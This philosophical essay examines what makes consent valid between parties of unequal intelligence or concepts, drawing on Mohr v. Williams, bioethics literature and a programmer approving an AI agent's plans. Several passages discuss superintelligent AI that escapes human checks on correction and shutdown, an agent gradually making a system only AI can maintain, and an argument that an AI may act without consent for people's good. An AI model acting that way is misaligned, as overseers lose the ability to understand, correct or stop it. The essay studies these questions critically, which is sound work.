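# Informed Authorization Between Parties of Unequal Intelligence and Different Concepts

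## What it means to authorize someone who knows more

To authorize another party is to permit it to do what would otherwise wrong the party giving permission or exceed the other's authority. People authorize surgeons to cut them, lawyers to bargain for them and banks to move their money. Often the party asking for permission knows far more than the party giving it, and lawyers, doctors and philosophers have long argued over what makes such permission valid. The same problem now arises when an AI system draws up a plan and the people who approve it could not have drawn it up themselves. In both settings, a weaker party gives or withholds permission, and a stronger party, which has more intelligence, knowledge or power, asks for it.

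### Two requests for permission

According to *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 opinion of the Minnesota Supreme Court, Mohr went to Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about trouble with her right ear. He found a large perforation in the eardrum, a polyp in the middle ear and probably some diseased bone, and she agreed to an operation on that ear. He could not fully examine her left ear until she was under anesthesia. He then judged it the worse of the two and operated on it instead.

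In a second *Mohr v. Williams* opinion, Lewis (1906) restated the rule that Williams had no authority to operate on Mohr's left ear without her consent, express or implied, and that if he operated without authority, he committed assault and battery. Whether Mohr had impliedly consented was still open on the evidence. The rule applies even if Williams was right about the left ear. He may well have been, and he was certainly better placed to judge than she was.

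Now suppose a programmer looks after a company's billing database and asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own, to make the database faster. The agent returns a plan of twenty steps and waits for her approval. She can read every step, but she couldn't have come up with the plan herself and can't tell whether step fourteen is necessary. The agent's reasons for choosing it might take her weeks to understand, if she could understand them at all.

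### What a yes does

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) starts with the example of someone late for a flight who asks to borrow a car. Until the owner agrees, the traveller has a duty not to take it. The owner's consent temporarily waives the right behind that duty, so taking the car no longer wrongs the owner as it would have before. Even with consent, taking the car may still be bad, for example if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family needs the car that week. Consent is valid when it succeeds in waiving the right.

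The waiver is narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person allowing another to do a particular thing to them, under a certain description of that thing. A man who lets his physician touch him as part of a cancer exam has not permitted the same touch for the physician's amusement, or by a passer-by. Mohr's consent was also limited to a particular surgeon and a particular ear. The description matters a good deal between unequal parties, since the stronger party usually chooses the words that the weaker party agrees to.

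Philosophers disagree about what makes the waiver take effect. On the mental state view, the consenter only has to form the right state of mind, such as privately waiving the claim. On the behavioural view, they must also communicate it, or at least try to. Renzo thinks both camps focus too much on the consenter. The recipient also has a stake in the consent, because people who don't know what duties they have can wrong someone in good faith. Anyone who asks permission from someone who agrees to nearly everything has reason to worry about this.

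Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, likewise holds that consent matters morally mainly because of its effect on the relationship between the people involved. That helps explain why Williams's expertise about ears did not settle Mohr's case. It was relevant to whether the operation was a good idea, but her consent affected what he owed her.

### Signing and authorizing

Hospitals cannot observe whether a patient's waiver has succeeded, so they collect signatures. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that "informed consent" has two quite different meanings. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorization, an act by which a patient or research subject permits a professional to proceed. In the second, which they call effective consent, it is whatever satisfies the institution's rules.

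Autonomous authorization and legally valid consent can occur separately. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who wants to give a kidney to her identical twin, Martie, after a car accident. She has discussed it with the transplant team and her friends, and has expected for years to face this decision. Her authorization is clearly autonomous, but it has no legal effect because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at twenty-one. Their example of the reverse is a real North Carolina statute, under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the patient had not. The form was valid even if nobody had told the patient anything, provided that a reasonable person would have consented if informed.

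For Faden and Beauchamp, a patient or subject gives consent in the first sense when they (1) have substantial understanding, (2) are substantially free from control by others, and (3) intentionally (4) authorize a professional to do something. Because the first two conditions need only be met substantially, the decision doesn't have to be perfectly informed or perfectly free, though how much understanding is enough is a harder question. Faden and Beauchamp deliberately leave out disclosure. A physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything to her.

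People most easily overlook the condition of authorization itself. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not permit it, and Faden and Beauchamp think that patients often submit to their doctors in the same way. To authorize someone, on their account, is to use whatever right or control one has in the situation to give that person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what they then do. The authorizer has to understand that they are doing this. A patient who does understand may even authorize the doctor to make every medical decision. But in an American survey that they cite, one of the most popular explanations of "informed consent" was that the patient lets the doctor do whatever is necessary or best, and 21 percent of respondents said they had no understanding of the term.

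Something similar may be happening with AI systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show that, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic also published it to support a change that removes most of the permission prompts. Users evidently do push back on plans, though a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else built.

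### Ability, concepts and power

A capability gap is a difference in how well two parties can reason, predict and plan. For example, a chess master and a novice might play as partners who must agree on each move. The master wants to give up a rook because it forces mate in nine. The novice knows what a rook is, why losing one is bad and what mate is, but he can't see that the mate is there. Given time and a patient teacher, he could go through the line move by move without needing a new concept.

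Parties may also differ in ontology, the set of kinds, objects and relations each uses to represent the world. An ontology gap exists where some of one party's concepts have no ready counterpart in the other's, and it can open between people of equal ability. One example is the trust, in which one person (the trustee) owns property but must hold it for the benefit of another. In *Trust and Corporation* (1904), the English legal historian F. W. Maitland imagined an English lawyer who opens the new German Civil Code and cannot find the trust. A German friend asks him whether it should have gone under the law of things, with ownership, or under the law of obligations, with debts and contracts. Maitland could not give either answer without misleading his reader. The beneficiary's right might ultimately be a claim against a particular person, but for many practical purposes English lawyers had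 treated it as a right in the thing itself, and people habitually thought of it as a kind of ownership.

In *The Unincorporated Body*, a talk from about the same time, Maitland mentions a letter from a very learned German historian, familiar with many kinds of law, who wrote that he did not understand the English trust. Suppose an English negotiator asks an equally able German one to agree to put a piece of land in trust. If the German thinks of this as a contract, he will expect that someone outside the agreement who later buys the land can ignore it. In English law, as Maitland explains it, a buyer who knew of the trust, or would have known after a prudent check, becomes a trustee too. If the German thinks of the trust as plain ownership, he will do better, but he will be wrong about the rare buyer who paid for the land in good faith, had no way of knowing about the trust, and can ignore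 it. A higher IQ would not help him much, because he needs either the concept of a trust or a list of what happens in each case.

Gaps like this can narrow. Thévenoz concludes in *Trusts: The Rise of a Global Legal Concept* that the trust has since gained acceptance around the world but lost some of its distinctiveness in the process.

The programmer with her twenty-step plan could be facing either gap. If the agent chose step fourteen through a long chain of ordinary engineering reasons, she is in the novice's position. If it chose the step because of a regularity in the data that engineers have no word for, she is closer to the German lawyer's position, and a longer explanation in the same vocabulary might not help her understand it.

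Having more power is different from having more knowledge or intelligence. A prison guard may be less intelligent than a prisoner and share all his concepts, but the prisoner's consent still counts for very little. A tax adviser may know far more than her client but have little power over him, because he can dismiss her at any time. Power threatens consent even when understanding is perfect, because it affects the freedom to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practitioner who invites her own patient to join a study she runs. She makes no threat, but the patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines. Many people regard his consent as involuntary even if she did nothing to cause the fear, because of the usual inequality between doctors and patients.

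Still, power tends to go to the more capable party. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people who delegate a task keep control by monitoring the delegate, judging the results and revoking the job if necessary. When the delegate is vastly more capable, the relationship may reverse, because the delegate understands the people in charge much better than they understand it. Rost is writing about superintelligent government, which nobody has observed, so the argument is a prediction. But Mohr was in a similar position on a smaller scale, because while she was unconscious she could not watch Williams, assess what he was doing or tell him to stop.

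### Why the stronger party has to ask

Plato thought someone who wants good government should go to a person able to govern, just as a sick man should go to a physician. If the physician knows best, it is not obvious why he should need the patient's permission. Philosophers have given several reasons, which lead to different views of what a weaker party needs.

The simplest reason to ask for consent is to protect the weaker party from harm. Patients usually care about their own good more than their doctors do, and they know more about the non-medical parts of it. But consent protects only as well as the weaker party can spot harm. Patients are often more biased and ignorant about medicine than physicians are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that they will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have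 had. If protection were the only reason to ask, a stronger party who was reliable and well-meaning enough could stop asking.

Since the 1970s most bioethicists have appealed to autonomy instead. If a Jehovah's Witness of sound mind refuses a blood transfusion, doctors must respect the refusal even though he may die, because the decision is his to make. On this view the weaker party needs to understand the choice, since a person who is badly mistaken about what they are choosing is hardly governing themselves. Medical practice does not quite fit this view, because doctors may not force a safe and useful operation on a patient who refuses it through a simple misunderstanding, even though his refusal isn't autonomous. Either something besides autonomy makes an uninformed refusal binding, or autonomy just means having the right to make the final decision within some domain, however badly one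 decides.

In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, Healey (2022) disputes the usual autonomy-based view that consent is valuable because it gives people control over what others may do, which he calls the Gate Opener Model. The dispute matters especially when the parties have different concepts. On the Gate Opener Model, one party can consent without sharing the other's concepts. If part of the point of consent is that the two parties understand each other, a difference in concepts looks like a more serious obstacle.

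Other writers, including Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, see consent requirements as protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. A weaker party would then need honest treatment more than comprehension. One version of the argument goes further and holds that people only need ready access to the relevant information in case they come to suspect abuse. Very large gaps in understanding would then be tolerable. But suppose a doctor gives an excellent and honest explanation, then finds that her patient has still misunderstood a crucial risk. She seems to owe him another attempt, even though no one has abused him.

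Non-domination gets less attention in bioethics, though it may suit unequal parties best. The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whom Rost draws, holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person is benevolent and never does. This view makes good sense of research participants' right to withdraw at any point. The weaker party needs a standing power to contest and stop the stronger party's actions, which they might have without understanding those actions very well. But non-domination has trouble explaining why doctors must ask permission even when supervisors watch them so closely that they could not mistreat a patient with impunity.

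None of these reasons has clearly won, so it would be a mistake to state the question in a way that assumes one of them. Suppose that a stronger party S asks a weaker party W for permission to do an act A, under a description D. W could not have devised A, cannot reconstruct all of S's grounds for proposing it, and may lack some of the concepts S uses to represent it. W says yes. For that yes to waive W's right against A, what must W have understood? What must S have disclosed, and what must S have refrained from doing? What power must W have had to refuse A or to stop it later? And do the answers require W to be about as intelligent as S, or the two to share an ontology?

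## Whether valid consent needs minds of comparable ability

One view is that W's agreement cannot count for much unless W is about as able as S. Few people would apply this to a surgeon and her patient, where the gap comes mostly from training. The view is more tempting when S is so far ahead that no amount of training would let W catch up.

### Governing people who cannot follow the reasons

Rost defends something close to this answer in the case of government. He imagines an AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that holds a limited public office such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the office, and they must reauthorize it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on the AI turning against the people it serves.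 He then applies six tests to the arrangement, most of them from political theory.

| Test | What it asks | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it show its reasoning, answer for it and face penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
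| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural when it persists however engineers build the system and gets worse as the gap in ability widens. He thinks institutional design could help with subsidiarity and resilience. Several AI systems that check one another would avoid a single point of failure, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. But those limits may erode even if nobody breaks a rule. Legislators who see the system do its first job well may sensibly vote to give it another, and then another, until they have little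 left to govern, even though they authorized every step.

Legitimacy is a harder problem. Rost takes his test from John Rawls, who held that the exercise of political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept a justification they can't follow. Sometimes they can't follow it only because it is secret, which Rost calls opacity. American judges have used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and its developer kept the workings private as a trade secret. The program was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if they had seen it. A superintelligent system's reasoning might instead be incomprehensible even to people who could inspect all of it. Rawls had no reason to say what a public justification would look like in that case.

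Non-domination has a similar problem. When an institution dominates people, republicans like Pettit want to reform it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. If the domination comes from the capability gap itself, there is nothing for them to reform. Pettit also assumes that people can tell when someone interferes with them arbitrarily, and he doesn't explain what contesting a decision means for people who can't.

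Rost's point that checks can fail together may be the most useful part of his paper for consent. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else next time. A superintelligent official would strain all of these checks at once, because each relies on overseers who can judge the official's work. If Rost is right, adding more checks won't make up for W's lack of understanding when those checks require W to judge what S did.

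Rost anticipates the objection that his tests are rigged, since tests drawn from democratic theory will fail anything that citizens cannot understand. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do fairly well on accountability, while the use of COMPAS in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that people must be able to understand the power held over them. Someone who judges governments purely by outcomes could accept most of Rost's findings without being troubled by them.

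Rost is writing about whole populations, including people who never agreed to anything, and he draws no conclusion about individual consent. But one can build an argument about consent out of his materials:

1. W's consent to an act is valid only if W can judge, at least roughly, whether to permit it.
2. W can judge this only by following S's reasons for the act or by checking independently how well S's earlier acts turned out.
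3. If S is far more capable than W, W cannot follow S's reasons.
4. If S is far more capable than W, W cannot check independently how S's earlier acts turned out.
5. So if S is far more capable than W, W's consent to S's acts is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 2 looks too strong. The owner of a car can decide whether to lend it without following the borrower's reasons or knowing anything about his record, because she knows what a day without the car would mean for her. The argument would be stronger if W could not know even what consenting would mean for W.

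### What the ants could have agreed to

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes a W in that position. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human could have imagined, but no human can give an example of one. So he supposes that ants could somehow direct humans, and writes a series of short memoirs by humans who serve them.

In the second memoir, the humans can do as they like, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction, so they breed anteaters on vast farms. They drop each animal next to an ant colony so that they can spear it at once. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but this arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average. If the ants understood it, they would prefer to have no humans around. But they couldn't have foreseen it, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards,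 because they can't grasp what an anteater farm is.

The humans in the fifth memoir may study whatever they like, but may act only in ways that the ants would recognize. When a fungus infects a colony, the humans lead the infected ants away and keep the healthy ones from following. Many colonies still collapse, but the humans may not develop or use an antifungal, because that would be too far beyond anything the ants could understand.

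The seventh memoir is by a spaceship engineer whose job is to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want this. The Council gave up asking them long ago and now argues over how to interpret their behavior. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want has an answer, since ants that could comprehend space travel would have to differ from actual ants. If the Council decided to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for ants.

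Conitzer is asking how to direct a superintelligent AI, and his ants never consent to anything, but each memoir corresponds to something W might do when S has options that W has no concepts for. W might give a general permission, which could allow the anteater farm. W might permit only what it recognizes, and miss out on the antifungal. Or W might leave S to work out what W would have wanted, and then S's own values would decide whatever W's wishes leave open.

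The analogy makes W's position look worse than it has to be. In another of the memoirs, the humans manage to tell the ants where predators are. Ants who can understand that message couldn't grasp the idea of a farm, but they might grasp that humans keep bringing predators to the nest, which would be enough for them to object. Unlike ants, people can also notice when they don't understand something, so the programmer can reject step fourteen because nobody has managed to explain it to her.

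### Wikler's gifted minority

The case against requiring comparable minds goes back to Daniel Wikler's *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), a title that uses the clinical term of its day. Wikler, a philosopher, asked what entitles adults of ordinary intelligence to take decisions away from adults with mild intellectual disabilities. If being more intelligent, and so deciding better, were enough, gifted people could take decisions away from ordinary adults, who would not accept that.

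Wikler's alternative is to treat competence as a threshold. A task such as managing a bank account requires a certain level of ability. Anyone who reaches that level can do the task, and further intelligence makes little difference to their right to do it.

One could object that the gifted are only somewhat more intelligent than everyone else, while a superintelligent AI would be vastly more so, and that perhaps only an enormous gap undermines W's standing. But it is hard to say why an enormous gap would matter unless it left W unable to do something W needs to do, such as tell what S is proposing. That explanation again appeals to a threshold. On this view, premises 3 and 4 describe ways W might fall below the threshold, and the size of the gap is only a rough sign that W has fallen below it.

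In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), the philosopher David Estlund similarly holds that interfering with someone for their own good is sometimes justified when they fall below some threshold of competence and the interference would avoid a serious enough error. He adds that greater competence alone doesn't entitle anyone to interfere with a person who is already quite competent. The stronger party's ability still matters, since an incompetent guardian may not interfere either.

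Wikler and Estlund discuss who may overrule whom, which may be a separate question from whether someone's consent is valid. Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that the two questions are separate. In their view, the power to waive one's rights requires only the capacity to value things, while a claim against interference for one's own good requires more, namely the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. Neither capacity depends on how able the other party is.

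Bromwich and Millum discuss a case from Iowa, where prosecutors charged Henry Rayhons with sexual abuse for allegedly having sex with his wife, Donna, who had severe dementia and lived in a nursing home. Prosecutors could not prove to a jury that it had happened, and he went free. Donna was always pleased to see him, and he said that she sometimes asked for sex. They think that if Donna could still value things, she could consent, as long as her consent met the other conditions for validity. But if she was no longer responsible for her decisions, her caregivers still had a duty to work out whether sex with her husband was good for her overall.

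Limited ability can still make a person's consent to a particular request invalid. Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to do so again. He can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma for long enough to compare them, but it would be strange to say that he therefore can't agree to give blood. Medhi also has leukemia, and his doctors could enroll him in an early trial that tests how toxic a new drug is. However often they explain this, he believes that the drug will cure him. Most people would not want him to make that decision alone. The gap in ability between Medhi and his doctors is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The trial simply requires him to understand more than giving blood does.

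Some bioethicists go further and ask for more competence when a choice carries more risk. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* discusses an objection, developed by Mark Wicclair, that a patient may then count as competent if she accepts a treatment and incompetent if she refuses it. The paper suggests that this may be less odd than it sounds. If someone gets a sum right, we trust that she can do it, while a wrong answer is some evidence that she can't. But this test needs someone who already knows the right answer, and between W and S that will usually be S. S could then treat every yes as competent and every no as a sign of confusion, so there would be little point in asking W. If W's competence is to protect W, someone has to assess it before learning what W decides.

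### Who sets the threshold

How much ability a task needs depends partly on how people have arranged the world, and a stronger party may be able to rearrange it. Wikler saw this difficulty in 1979 and returned to it in a later chapter, which Hanson (2009) quotes in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities often don't seem slow to themselves on certain farms, and only come to seem so when they move to the city. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, which makes some people incompetent. They then need supervision in a place that has become dangerous for them, and lose some of their rights.

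Wikler asks whether people with artificially enhanced intelligence would be within their rights to supervise everyone else, presumably with humanitarian intent, and he answers yes. He also wonders whether this prospect offends ordinary people only because this time they would be the ones supervised. Hanson uses this scenario as a test for paternalists. Anyone who thinks their superior mind entitles them to run other people's lives should say whether they would let enhanced people run theirs.

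*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a similar worry about politics. Ordinary adults set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand, and most people think this is permissible. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right, and leave ordinary people unable to take part in the system that governs them.

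*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies to Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people, but does not let enhanced people restrict the liberties of people with normal abilities. This protects normal adults well as long as they remain competent, but less well if enhanced people can first make the world too complicated for them to cope with.

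Something like this could happen to the programmer without anyone intending it. Suppose she approves the twenty-step plan and the database gets faster. Over the next year she approves forty more plans, each a sensible improvement, and the agent rebuilds the system into one that only an AI can maintain. When plan forty-two arrives, she is no longer competent to approve changes to her own database, even though she is as intelligent as before.

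It matters who made the task hard, and whether they had to. A surgeon who writes his consent form in Latin can't excuse himself by saying the patient couldn't read it. Similarly, if the agent could have kept the database intelligible with little extra effort, the programmer's incompetence is partly its doing and shouldn't count against her right to decide. Cases are harder when the complexity is worth having. Cities, for example, are hard to live in partly because of things that make most of their residents better off. Wikler treated the choice of how demanding to make a society as partly a question of justice, because simpler and more demanding societies disadvantage different people. The threshold view can't settle that question by itself.

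### Deferring to a good record

Even if W falls below the threshold, S's right to decide still needs a justification. Rost uses Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a crime-prediction program, but not treat them as settling a sentence. Later research gives reason to doubt that the program predicted crime better than the judges did, but even if it had, that would not have given it the right to decide who goes to prison.

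But Estlund doesn't think knowledge is irrelevant to ruling. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, he argues that even people who defend democracy as a matter of right must answer the challenge from alternatives that would make much better decisions. He thinks there may well be an answer.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz allowed expertise a larger role. On his service conception of authority, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, as long as they can assess its track record. Raz was explaining when to obey, but a good track record could also give W a good reason to agree. Suppose the novice and the master play a hundred games as partners. They win forty-five of the fifty in which the novice defers to the master, and five of the fifty in which he insists on his own moves. The novice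 then has an excellent reason to agree to the rook sacrifice, even though he can't see the mate.

Rost accepts that this works for moderate gaps, and that people evaluate central banks and public health agencies in roughly this way. But he objects that when the gap is very large, a superintelligent system may change the world so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it. The system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to evaluate it, and it may be the only one able to tell them whether those measures still capture what they care about.

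These objections are much more serious for some tasks than for others. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, and the master can't change them. The programmer is nearly as well placed on some points, since she can time her queries and compare the invoices with last month's. A parent who takes an AI's advice on raising a child is much worse off, because the parent can't see how the child would have turned out otherwise, and the AI may well influence what the parent wants for the child. Rost himself suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge outcomes. So premise 4 holds for some acts and fails for others, even when S is the same. W also can't learn much from a record about kinds of acts that S has never tried, or about disasters too rare to have happened yet.

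### What the weaker party would have said

If W can neither follow the plan nor judge the record, S might hope to rely on hypothetical consent, which is what W would agree to with better information or more intelligence. A stronger party might hope to do this when actual consent is impossible or too slow.

Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have a great deal of control over. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in any setting, and who can therefore get the child to show almost any sign of agreement. Kumar thinks that a hard problem remains even if the babysitter wants to respect the child's autonomy.

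A commenter on Kumar's post is less troubled by this. He thinks it both likely and right that the stronger party will sometimes act without consent, if its basic motive is the weaker party's well-being. The babysitter should offer the child a choice when the child can understand the alternatives, and otherwise distract the child before it gets into danger. She does things the child has not agreed to but would agree to if it were as capable as she is. The commenter argues that consent assumes each person is the best judge of their own well-being, which is nearly always true between adults but would not be true between him and a superintelligence aligned with him.

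*Moral Strategies at Different Capability Levels*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes three ways of being altruistic. Care is concern for someone's welfare, as the carer defines it, and mainly makes sense toward those who are much less capable, such as infants and animals. Cooperation is concern for someone's ability to achieve their own goals, and it suits people of comparable capability. Ngo associates it with honesty and fairness. Deference is obedience and loyalty, and mainly makes sense toward trustworthy agents who are much more capable.

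Asking for consent seems to belong with cooperation. Ngo says only where each attitude *mainly* makes sense, so a large gap in capability doesn't by itself mean that S owes W care, W owes S deference, and consent has no role. Lawyers rightly cooperate with clients who know far less law than they do, because the client is competent to decide what she wants from the case. Deference also makes sense only toward trustworthy agents, and W still needs a way to find out whether S is one. One participant in the discussion called the categories useful but was very wary of recommending care toward the less capable, because of paternalism.

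Hypothetical consent has a more basic problem, which Ronald Dworkin pointed out in 1973. Rawls had tried to derive principles of justice from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

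The babysitter's argument fails even though her case differs from Dworkin's. He would have agreed to that sale out of ignorance, while she appeals to what the child would agree to with more knowledge. Suppose the owner of a painting would gladly sell it if she knew that prices will collapse next month. A dealer who knows this may tell her, but he may not take the painting while she is out and leave a fair price for it. Consent changes what the dealer owes her because of something she does, and she hasn't done anything yet.

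Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* defends a role for hypothetical consent by separating two concerns that people tend to conflate as autonomy. Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is roughly living in line with what one cares about. Paramedics treating an unconscious woman can't give her the final say, but they can try not to act against her deepest commitments. Asking what she would have agreed to is a sensible way to do that.

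The paramedics' actions are easiest to defend because they can't wait. Mohr was also unconscious, but Williams could have let her wake up and told her about the left ear. If the gap between S and W is permanent, waiting won't help, and S ends up in the Council's position. S may then know very little about what W would want, because S has to imagine a more intelligent W who is very different from the actual one. Acting on a guess about W's wishes may still be better for W than ignoring them entirely, but the guess doesn't waive W's rights.

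The commenter's two examples, the baby and the superintelligence, are also less alike than he suggests, because the baby has never agreed to be distracted. The commenter is an adult who says he would want a superintelligence aligned with him to keep him away from dangers too complex for him to understand. If he told such a system this, he would actually be consenting in advance to a policy, and he could say which dangers he meant. Another commenter similarly suggests that people might have preferences about how these interactions should go, which an AI could aim to respect. Unlike the baby, an adult who states such preferences knows that he is handing over decisions he won't be able to follow.

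### Slow to explain and impossible to explain

People say "W can't understand the plan" in two different situations. Sometimes W could understand it with enough time and help, as the novice could with the mate in nine. Rost gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but could be followed by a sufficiently diligent reader. In other cases, no amount of time or teaching would be enough, as with the ants and infectious disease.

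Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligent AI will understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of studying it. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that AI will be limited in this way, because that would require that nothing significant lies beyond what people can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He points out that after a century of quantum physics, people still have little intuitive grasp of it.

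People give valid consent to MRI scans, which depend on the quantum behavior of atomic nuclei. The patient needs to know that the machine is loud and narrow and that she can't bring metal into the room, but neither she nor the radiographer needs an intuitive grasp of nuclear spin. So even if people can never understand parts of a superintelligent system's reasoning, they may still be able to understand enough of what it proposes to do to them to give valid consent.

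Even when S could explain a plan given enough time, S may not want to wait. An AI agent can produce plans much faster than the programmer can study them, and after a while she may be no more able to authorize them than an ant would be. But the obstacle is then partly S's pace, and S can slow down, send fewer plans or choose simpler ones. A commenter on Kumar's post describes another way S could help, an unpublished idea called "bounded empowerment", in which a superhuman AI would help a person partly by changing the world and partly by telling them how to use the options they already have. He admits that the calculations would be wildly intractable and that the result might still feel patronizing. Researchers have also tried teaching people new concepts taken from AI systems, which would narrow an ontology gap more directly.

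When a plan can't be fully explained, the validity of consent depends heavily on which part is missing. Suppose the humans in Conitzer's fifth memoir could tell the ants that they want to spread something on the nest, and that far fewer ants will die but some of the aphids might. The ants would know nothing about fungi or how the treatment works, but they would have something definite to accept or refuse. Now suppose an AI system tells the people of a town that it wants to do something to them that isn't close to any concept they have, and that it can't say which of the things they care about will change. They might trust the system and say yes, but it is hard to see what they would have permitted. A patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best at least knows roughly what sorts of things doctors do.

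## How much the authorizing party must understand

If competence is a threshold, W need not be as intelligent as S, but W must still understand something. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) describes a case where philosophers disagree about how much understanding is required.

Miguel has stage IV lung cancer and has nearly run out of treatments. His oncologist, Dr. Llewellyn, tells him about a trial of a vaccine that might help his immune system kill the cancer cells. It is a Phase 1 trial, in which researchers mainly study safety, and he is very unlikely to benefit. She gives him a form that covers the purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks if he is worried about the risks. The question surprises him, because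 he is sure the vaccine is safe given that she is a doctor.

### Substantial understanding

Faden and Beauchamp hold that a patient authorizes a treatment only if he substantially understands it. Millum and Bromwich take this to mean that Miguel must understand the facts about the trial that would sway his decision, which usually include its dangers. Miguel didn't believe the trial had any risks, so he never weighed them against the small chance of benefit. He might have joined even if he had, since he had little left to try. But on this account his consent was probably invalid, however carefully Dr. Llewellyn explained the trial.

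Millum and Bromwich object with two variations on the case. Suppose the injection has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first variation, Dr. Llewellyn knows only about A and B, and no scientist has suspected C or D. She tells Miguel about A and B and warns him that there may be others. His consent seems valid, because otherwise hardly anyone could consent to an experimental drug. In the second variation, she also knows about C and keeps it to herself, and his consent now seems invalid. But Miguel understands the same things in both variations and is equally able to protect himself. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the difference lies in Dr. Llewellyn's conduct, because by withholding C she takes control of a decision that should be his.

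A defender of the demanding account could require Miguel to understand only the relevant facts that his doctor knows. But it is hard to see why the information he needs for his decision should depend on what she has read. This version also makes Miguel's consent invalid if beards terrify him and Dr. Llewellyn knows that the trial's lead investigator has one but doesn't think to mention it. He would have refused if he had known about the beard, yet his consent seems perfectly good.

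These cases show that a doctor can invalidate consent by hiding a risk, but not that ignorance never invalidates consent by itself. Faden and Beauchamp can accept the first point, because freedom from control by others is already one of their conditions. They also require only substantial understanding, which a patient can have without knowing about dangers that nobody has discovered. It is harder for them to say how much understanding is substantial, and to justify that threshold.

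### Knowing the act and knowing its context

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, distinguishes two things a person might have to understand. One is a rudimentary description of the act, such as "someone will inject me with an experimental vaccine". The other is the act's context, which includes its purpose, risks and benefits, and similar information about the alternatives. Miguel understood the description but not the context.

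Understanding a description doesn't require correct beliefs about what will happen. In one of Dougherty's examples, a nurse tells a patient that a physician will put a tube down his throat to take cells from his stomach lining. The patient thinks the nurse is confused and the tube is for taking photographs, as it was last time. Since he doesn't mind either procedure, he consents to both rather than argue. The nurse is right, and his consent covers the biopsy even though he expected photographs, because he has the concepts he needs to think of a biopsy and permit one.

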